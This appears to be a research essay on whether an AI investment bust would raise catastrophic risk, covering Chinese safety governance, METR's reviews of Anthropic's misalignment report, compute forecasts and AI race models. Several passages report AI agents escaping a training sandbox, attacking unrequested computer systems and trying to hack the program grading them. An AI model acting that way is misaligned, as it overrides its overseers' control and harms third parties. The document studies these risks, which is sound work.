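China's guidance on catastrophic risks is voluntary. The standards committee TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. A second version in 2025 introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the third version, from September 2026, explicitly includes loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the internet regulator uses these updates to keep its influence without writing new binding law. The updates may still lead to law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Alibaba, Huawei and many of the country's most influential technical bodies helped with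 the second version, and thinks it could become a basis for later policy.

China has also tried voluntary commitments and testing. Thirteen companies have signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT, a government-linked institute, has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In 2025 a group of leading Chinese experts presented a new association as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence pivotal in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, but expect it to face substantial obstacles at home.

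Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials recently announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Until it passes, a Chinese developer can obey every binding rule without testing a model for the most dangerous abilities.

### Recent steps by Chinese companies

Several Chinese companies became more careful in the fall of 2026, after the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for catastrophic risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to Thorbecke. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training data. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. DeepSeek paid an outside organization to assess whether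 V4 Pro could escape human control, although CAISI had been able to test that model in April.

These steps make the July grades somewhat out of date. If the reviewers had graded Tencent in November, it might well have scored above Zhipu and Alibaba. But one detailed report does not show that Tencent will test its next model as thoroughly, or that it would delay a release if the results were bad.

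Chinese research on these risks is growing too. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the increase is weak evidence about the precautions companies take.

### How safe the most careful lab is

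Anthropic has the highest overall grade, and it lets outsiders examine its reasoning more than most developers do. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

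Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe is low. It argues that the models probably cannot do much that Anthropic doesn't know about, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model in time. If each of these claims were sound, the risk would stay low even if one of them later failed.

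METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

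The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut parts of it but did neither.

METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that this time Anthropic did remove material, cutting most of the evidence METR had found most informative and saying it could help other developers move faster.

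If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the same is true of weaker models from less careful labs. A Chinese model that trails by several months may be too weak to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer, however little it has been tested. As models improve, this protection disappears and labs need effective safeguards and tests. Anthropic has more of both than DeepSeek, but METR's review gives little reason to think it has enough.

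Outside review is useful even when the results are uncomfortable. Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that it did not notice for eleven months. A lab that publishes nothing could have the same problem without anyone outside finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside the participating companies could escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developer did.

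The leading labs are weaker on rules for pausing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's executives can overrule its safety advisory group. The three Chinese companies in the index have not published a framework, so they have made no comparable promise.

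Companies sometimes hold models back without a firm rule requiring it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Zhipu did, more briefly, with GLM-5.3. Anthropic gave up more, because it went months without selling its best model.

### What is known about state programs

The Future of Life Institute grades only companies, and few governments have built models strong enough to need much testing. Existing public programs vary widely. Switzerland's Apertus is open enough for outsiders to check far more of its developers' work than they can at any private frontier lab. In 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a framework for catastrophic risks and used it to test leading models from several companies. DeepSeek, a private company, had published less by then.

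A classified program would publish none of this, so the best evidence comes from other dangerous technologies. In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

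The Sverdlovsk case applies to AI only in part. The laboratory belonged to a weapons program that violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so officials had more to hide than the managers of a national AI lab would. Users would also notice many failures in an AI product. But a secret program could hide a failure inside its own computers, such as a model that copied itself or deceived its testers, and other labs would not learn from it. Sverdlovsk is a reason to worry more about secrecy than about public ownership, since there was no private anthrax program to show whether a company would have been more careful.

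Government supervision might not help much either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* of US-China talks finds that the bodies with authority over AI in both countries lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models. A state lab's own staff would then be almost the only people able to judge whether its models were safe.

### Would followers become more careful at the frontier?

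Chinese developers might take more care if they led, because their models would then be the most dangerous ones available. Consistent with this, Zhipu began releasing weights in stages with GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at hacking. Western labs also wrote most of their safety frameworks as their models grew stronger.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to insist on more care. A Lawfare article predicts that regulators will eventually restrict very capable open models, because criminals will use them for hacking and some of the attacks will embarrass the Communist Party. Thorbecke argues that a party so concerned with control has little to gain from machines that act on their own. In July Schaefer (2026), of the consultancy Trivium China, wrote that Beijing puts AI's long-term development ahead of building the most advanced model quickly, and is willing to slow releases.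 Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs of a system that would regulate open models according to their risk.

Official statements are weaker evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many in favor of international rules, but a government gives up little by supporting rules that do not exist yet. At their September summit, Xi and Trump agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026), but neither agreed to slow anything down. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the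 near term.

Experience in the United States also gives reason to doubt that developers become more careful when they reach the frontier. The leading American labs weakened their promises to pause while they were at the frontier, under pressure from one another. xAI trained one of the largest models of 2025, yet it fell from fourth to seventh place in the next safety index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A Chinese lab that took the lead would face the same pressure from other Chinese labs close behind it, and perhaps from Google.

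Open releases also attract customers, investors and staff, as Webster points out, so a leader might not want to stop them. A start-up that had just lost its investors would also have less money for testing.

Chinese developers that reached the frontier would probably do more to prevent cyberattacks than to look for misalignment in models they use internally. Victims of cyberattacks would complain and the government would be embarrassed, whereas failures in internal models might go unnoticed, and Chinese law does not yet require developers to test for misalignment in them. Chinese developers could copy many of these tests from American labs, which publish their methods. But if a bust had ended much of the American labs' frontier work, nobody might have published tests for the newest models.

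## How much would a bust slow AI, and what is the extra time worth?

A bust could delay frontier AI by a few weeks to more than two years. The delay would depend mostly on whether companies stopped building data centers, since share prices can fall a long way without interrupting training runs.

### How money becomes progress

Labs use compute to train new models and to run the experiments that show them how to train better ones. Better methods get more out of the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies training compute by the efficiency of a lab's methods to get "effective compute". A lab that doubles both has four times as much effective compute.

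Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast methods improve. They imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly three or four a year.

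METR measures the results by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours.

That doesn't mean a company can hand over any three-day job, because some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time (METR, 2026). The 27 hours is also a rough figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time matters more for estimating a delay.

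AI systems now do part of AI research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of this research once it could complete tasks that take people tens of hours, and this seems to be happening. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other labs' models.

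A bust could take away some of this speed-up, because AI systems that do research need chips too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by both people and AI, and compute means research chips. In this model, a lab that lost half its research chips but none of its labor would slow by 27%. If AI did all the labor and also had to run on half as many chips, the pace would fall by 50%. Automation could therefore make a lab more vulnerable to losing compute.

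Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers sped up, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that does not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

### What slower compute growth would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate. In its model, training compute raises the time horizon directly, and experimental compute raises it by improving methods. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. If compute growth halves but staff numbers keep growing at the old rate, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

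They tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same methods. More training compute lengthened the horizon at a similar rate in both families. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence. Their model also assumes that AI researchers cannot keep speeding up progress without more compute.

Recent results suggest that the link between training compute and time horizons is looser than this. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and now double in about half that time, yet Epoch AI still finds that training compute is growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, though, so it could have missed a recent acceleration.

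The faster pace has also made the paper's forecasts out of date. Using OpenAI's spending plans, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that slower compute growth would delay models that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. A working month is about 167 hours, which is only 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the current pace, models would get there in nine or ten months. At half the pace, they would take about 19 months, a delay of less than a year.

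### Why progress would continue on less money

Chips that are already installed would keep working after a bust. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If spending on chips then stayed flat and performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, capacity would grow about 1.9-fold in the next year and 1.7-fold in the year after. If spending fell by half, capacity would grow about 1.5-fold a year. These figures are a little high because they don't account for chips wearing out.

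Labs with cash could also take over chips that weaker companies gave up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Researchers could keep improving their methods on their existing chips, but probably not at full speed. Josephson found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the related objection that each new idea takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows if compute stays constant. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest form of this view, because extra labor made a large difference without faster growth in compute. Compute could still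 limit progress later.

### Three cases

The estimates below assume that a leading lab's compute normally grows fourfold a year (two doublings), as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so if progress is proportional to compute growth, each doubling adds 7 points.

| Case | Growth in a leading lab's compute | Progress at the frontier | Delay |
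|---|---|---|---|
| Short market fall | 3× for one year | 11 points instead of 14 | 2 to 3 months |
| Two-year freeze in new data centers | 2× a year for two years, then 1.5× a year for two | 22 points instead of 56 | About 29 months |
| OpenAI fails, Google continues | 4× a year at the survivors | 14 points a year | 0 to 2 months |

In the first case, AI shares halve and investors stop funding labs for three months, then return more cautiously. Something similar happened in 2022, when Nvidia's shares fell 60%, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November (Todd, 2024, *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. OpenAI is much more vulnerable, because the money it is known to have raised would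 last only a few months.

In the second case, no Western company, including Google, starts a new data center for two years. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so sites already under construction would keep opening during the freeze, and the gap in openings would come in the two years after it. The table assumes that owners leave some sites unfinished or partly empty, which halves the pace during the freeze, as in the earlier example of Chinese developers catching up. If owners finished and filled every site, the delay would be about 17 months, all of it after the freeze.

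A long freeze could also hold back chip production. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and a new advanced factory four to five. If chipmakers canceled those projects, labs would still be short of chips long after investors returned. A reader of Todd's newsletter argued that a crash could slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI has depended on exponentially growing investment. That seems right for a freeze in investment but not for a brief drop.

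In the third case, the frontier falls back only if OpenAI had the best model when it closed. The table assumes that the next lab is at most two months behind. The surviving labs might even speed up. If Google DeepMind took over OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it would nearly double its capacity, which was probably a little under 2 million at the end of 2025. By the same rule, that is worth about 6 points, but DeepMind would need many of those chips to serve OpenAI's former customers.

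The first two delay estimates are probably too high, because AI researchers may make some progress without more chips. If half of normal progress came from work that a bust did not affect, both delays would halve, to about 15 months for the freeze.

### What the extra time could buy

If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, as METR's reviewers thought, slower progress would make that protection last longer. It would also give researchers more time to develop safeguards for stronger models.

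But extra time helps only if people are working on safety. Suppose models that today's safeguards cannot handle are three years away, and a bust delays them by a year. The same number of safety researchers would get a third more work done before those models arrived. If a quarter of the researchers lost their funding at the start, the gain would disappear, because three-quarters of them working for four years would do only as much as all of them working for three.

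A delay of two or three months is too short to change much law. California passed its frontier AI law in less than a year, but the EU took more than four years to get from its first proposal in April 2021 to its first duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. International agreements can be just as slow. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, almost four years after countries signed the framework treaty behind it. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about superintelligence, so even 29 months might not be enough for a treaty.

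The public could benefit from a delay without waiting for governments to act. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that in a bubble, AI companies cannot earn enough to justify their investments, but the technology can still be useful. People would keep using existing models and learn where they fail. Software companies could use today's models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had better models.

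### Why much of it might be wasted

A bust could cut funding for safety work, as the collapse of FTX did. Todd warns that a crash in AI stocks could do similar, though hopefully less severe, damage. Safety teams at the labs would also have to compete for smaller budgets.

Safety research needs compute and good models to study. Cheaper chips would help universities, which could keep studying open-weight models. But if a lab closed, outsiders might lose access to its strongest models. Some dangerous behavior may also appear only in models that nobody has trained yet. A year spent studying today's models is therefore probably less useful than a year spent studying the last generation before the dangerous one, and an early bust would give researchers more time with the earlier models.

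Politicians might lose interest too. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that AI experts have earned their credibility by being right about rapid progress, so policymakers could stop listening to them once a bubble seems to have burst. Leicht also expects the core investment in frontier AI to survive. If Leicht is right on both points, a bust would weaken support for AI rules without slowing AI much.

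A bust would also weaken the companies that lobby against rules, so new laws might be easier to pass, but those laws might protect investors rather than address dangerous models. After the dot-com crash and the Enron scandal, for example, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) suggests that a wider financial crisis could be the AI bubble's most enduring legacy. Such a crisis would leave governments with even less attention for AI safety.

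### Could progress jump afterward?

Chips and ideas could accumulate during a bust and let AI progress jump once money returned. Suppose a lab bought no chips for two years and then spent its usual budget. At the recent rate of improvement, the same money would buy 2.2 times as much computing power. That is a little more than one doubling, or about 8 points, so the lab could gain roughly seven months of normal progress at once.

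Construction would not necessarily hold AI back. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and a bust would leave half-finished sites with power already connected. But chips might improve more slowly while chipmakers were short of customers. Researchers might also accumulate fewer ideas, because Josephson's finding implies that they need a lot of compute to discover the most valuable ones.

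On these figures, a jump would recover only part of the time lost in a long freeze. It could still be dangerous, because developers would have fewer intermediate models to test and the public would have less warning. Seven months of progress at once would be hardest to handle just as models reached a dangerous level.

### How a bust differs from a chosen slowdown

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that could help outsiders follow a coordinated slowdown, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how labs divide their compute. Developers could begin a chosen slowdown when safeguards were falling behind and lift it in steps as the safeguards improved.

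Nobody controls when a bust starts or ends. Investors are most likely to leave when AI progress is disappointing, which is when a delay is least needed. They may return as soon as a new model impresses them, whether or not anyone has made it safe. A bust also constrains only developers who need private money, so it could stop OpenAI within months while leaving Google and Alibaba free to keep training.

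## When would the change of developers outweigh the slower pace?

A bust would increase catastrophic risk if the harm from helping less careful developers take the lead outweighed the benefit of delaying dangerous AI. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, but a simple calculation shows how much delay would make up for a given change of developers.

### A simple calculation

We can divide the world's developers into groups and say that a group leads if it builds the first AI able to cause a catastrophe. Each group's risk is the chance that it leads multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. Total risk is the sum across groups.

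Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if a careful group leads and 15% if a less careful group does. Before the bust, the less careful group has a 15% chance of leading, so total risk is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 15%, or 10.75%. If the bust doubles that group's chance to 30%, total risk rises to 11.5%. The delay would then have to cut the risk under each group by about a fifteenth to bring the total back to 10.75%.

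The last column of the table assumes that each year of delay cuts everyone's risk by a tenth, which is also an invented figure.

| Risk if the less careful group leads | Total risk before the bust | Total risk after, without any delay | Cut needed to compensate | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10.15% | 10.3% | 1.5% | 2 months |
| 15% | 10.75% | 11.5% | 6.5% | 8 months |
| 30% | 13% | 16% | 19% | 24 months |

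Halving every risk in the table, including the careful group's 10%, would not change the last two columns. So two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about a bust if they agree on how many times riskier one group is than the other. Safety ratings do not give that ratio, because a company with half the score does not necessarily carry twice the risk.

A short market fall might delay the frontier by two or three months, and a two-year freeze in data centers might delay it by about 15 to 29 months. The delay from a short fall would not make up for the shift in the middle row, but a short fall probably would not double anyone's chance of leading. The delay from a freeze would make up for the shift in the middle row, but it would make up for the shift in the bottom row only if the higher estimate is right.

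The shift and the delay also depend on each other. Suppose AI becomes dangerous 28 points above today's frontier on Epoch AI's index, which is two years away at the recent pace of 14 points a year. If a bust halved the pace of every Western lab, including Google, they would need four years, a delay of 24 months. But a Chinese developer that starts 8 points behind and can keep up the 14-point pace without help from Western models would get there in 31 months, so the world would gain only seven months. The next table treats Chinese developers as the less careful group, with a 15% risk if they lead.

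| Case | Who leads | Delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 15% chance of a Chinese developer | None | 10.75% |
| Bust, Chinese developers only copy | 15% chance, as before | 24 months | 8.7% |
| Bust, Chinese developers are fully independent | A Chinese developer | 7 months | 14.1% |

When leadership moves, the delay is therefore also short. On these numbers, a bust raises risk only if the last row has more than about a 38% chance of being the true one. If a Chinese lead carried a 30% risk, that threshold would fall to 14%.

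How much each year of delay reduces the risk matters just as much. If each year halved the risk instead of cutting it by a tenth, total risk in the last row would be about 10%, slightly lower than without a bust. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), seems closer to this view. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". But he is writing about a planned slowdown, and a bust might leave fewer people to do that work.

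### What the calculation leaves out

In the calculation, the size of a group's lead doesn't affect its risk. If a narrower lead made every developer hurry and raised everyone's risk by a tenth, total risk in the 15% example would be 12.65% instead of 11.5%. The delay would then have to cut risk by 15% instead of 6.5% to compensate. A little extra haste by everyone can therefore raise risk more than the change of leader does.

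It also counts only the first developer to reach a dangerous level. The best open-weight models trail by about three months, so several groups could reach that level at almost the same time. If the careful and less careful groups both built dangerous systems, and their risks of 10% and 15% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23.5%. The number of groups that built such systems would then matter more than which group was first, and a bust that stopped either group would lower the total risk, even if the less careful one survived. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that carefully built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. If that is right, losing the careful group would also raise the risk from everyone else.

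The risk of misuse depends on who can use capable models as well as on who builds the best ones. A criminal can do more with a published model that is three months old than with a better model that its developer guards closely. A bust could first increase and later reduce the supply of new open models, and this risk with it, without changing who leads.

The less careful developers are not all Chinese. xAI got a lower safety rating than the best Chinese developers, so if a bust ended xAI's frontier work but not Google's, the chance that a less careful developer leads might fall.

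### Why a close race could make everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

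A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it a chance of success just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety to win is therefore worthwhile when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay in front, the leader keeps its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is bigger than *e*.

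With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 takes half of the possible precautions, and one ahead by 0.1 takes a tenth. The leader always wins in this version of the model, but a close follower makes the outcome more dangerous because the leader takes fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2.

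| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. More enmity between teams always increases the danger. A higher maximum capability reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

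A bust could push these results in either direction. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed while Google stayed well ahead of the Chinese labs, there would be fewer teams and perhaps a bigger gap at the top, since a leading American lab's closest rival has usually been another American lab. In the model, Google would then take more care. If every Western lab slowed and Chinese labs drew level, the leader's precautions would shrink to zero along with its lead. Enmity might also be higher, since it is probably greater between two developers whose governments see each other as military rivals than between two companies in California. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

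The percentages are not forecasts. Teams in the model choose their level of safety once, cannot make agreements and never run out of money. Safety only slows them down, whereas a real lab can win customers by being reliable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all teams equally, which fits a global catastrophe much better than a failed product.

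*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the opposite, that developers who skip safety work move faster and save money but bear all the risk themselves. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful, much as fear of lawsuits might. That reason is weaker for catastrophic risk because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Later models differ on whether danger alone can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second keeps players racing however large the possible catastrophe is. If a rival's disaster would hurt a developer as much as its own, holding back gives it little protection. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), find that two firms choosing how fast to advance can race forever when risk is low, but not when it is high. They also find that hidden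 capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found secrecy mostly helpful. The difference probably comes from the possibility of cooperation, since a developer that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rival has slowed down too.

The same paper cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. A bust that merged labs would shift resources away from speed, at least among the survivors.

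*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led people to make less safe choices in a simplified two-player race. Volunteers in a game are very different from a company's board, but the result suggests a problem with sorting developers into fixed groups, because an American lab that a bust pushed into second place might become less careful.

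### The argument over a leader's margin

People who want to protect a careful lab's lead argue that the lab can use that lead to make its models safer. A lab that is six months ahead can delay a model for three months to fix a problem and still be first. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI could still raise money then, but a lab with three months of cash left would find it much harder to stop.

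Amodei adds that a careful leader can improve other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others, so Anthropic would lose some, but not all, of this influence if it fell behind. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a careful leader loses some of the time it is trying to gain.

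The strongest objection is that the lead is small. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead on, by how much and for how long. Public evidence suggests a lead of about three months over the best open-weight models. Unreleased models could make it longer, but Amodei wants a year or two for alignment work, and no lab can get that much time from a three-month lead unless its rivals slow down too. The lead is therefore most useful if kept for emergencies or traded in a negotiation.

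People who would welcome any slowdown think no developer is safe enough to lead. If the risk is 10% under the careful group and 11% under the other, two months of delay make up for the change in the first table. The incident that persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace supports their view. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. OpenAI has the second-highest safety rating of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

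Even if all this is true, unsafe developers still differ in how they handle failures. OpenAI's failure became public, outside investigators examined it, and the company stopped training. A developer that hid a similar failure would leave others to repeat it. This argument is convincing about disclosure, where the gap between companies is large and visible, but less so about alignment itself, because METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards.

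Others expect followers to slow down along with the leaders, because they copy so much from them. In that case a bust would cause a long delay but little change in who leads, as in the middle row of the second table. Chinese labs make some progress of their own, so they could still catch up if Western labs slowed for long enough. Leading would be harder, because a developer in front has nobody to copy and would have to run its own failed experiments with fewer chips. Copying is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a lasting Chinese lead than to doubt a close race, which the race models suggest is dangerous in itself.

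Another objection is that concentrating power in a few Western companies is dangerous even if they are careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should trust the AI industry to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei proposed a slower race while his company was winning it. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Altman and Brockman also say, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, although their company benefits from the present arrangement.

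A bust would not necessarily make power less concentrated. It could leave Google as the only Western company at the frontier, which would concentrate power further. Chinese competitors would limit what Google could charge, but they answer to a government in which power is highly concentrated. Open-weight models spread power more widely than either, but they also create more opportunities for misuse. Public rules that apply to whichever developer leads would address the problem more directly than a change of leader.

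*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the goal of winning the race, because racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and makes opponents more likely to race. An American effort to regain its lead after a bust could therefore provoke the hurried Chinese program it was meant to beat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. A bust would probably increase that fear in Washington, though it might reduce it in Beijing.

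### Would a bust help leading developers agree to slow down?

Several governments and companies took a step toward common rules on November 9, 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. In the full text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. On open weights, they only acknowledge that people can remove safeguards and that the risk needs attention.

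The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese company is on either list. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

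A severe bust would hit Anthropic and OpenAI hardest and leave Google and Alibaba best able to continue, so it would move frontier work from companies that signed to companies that did not. In September, Google, Meta and xAI signed a separate, voluntary White House accord that includes internal and external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

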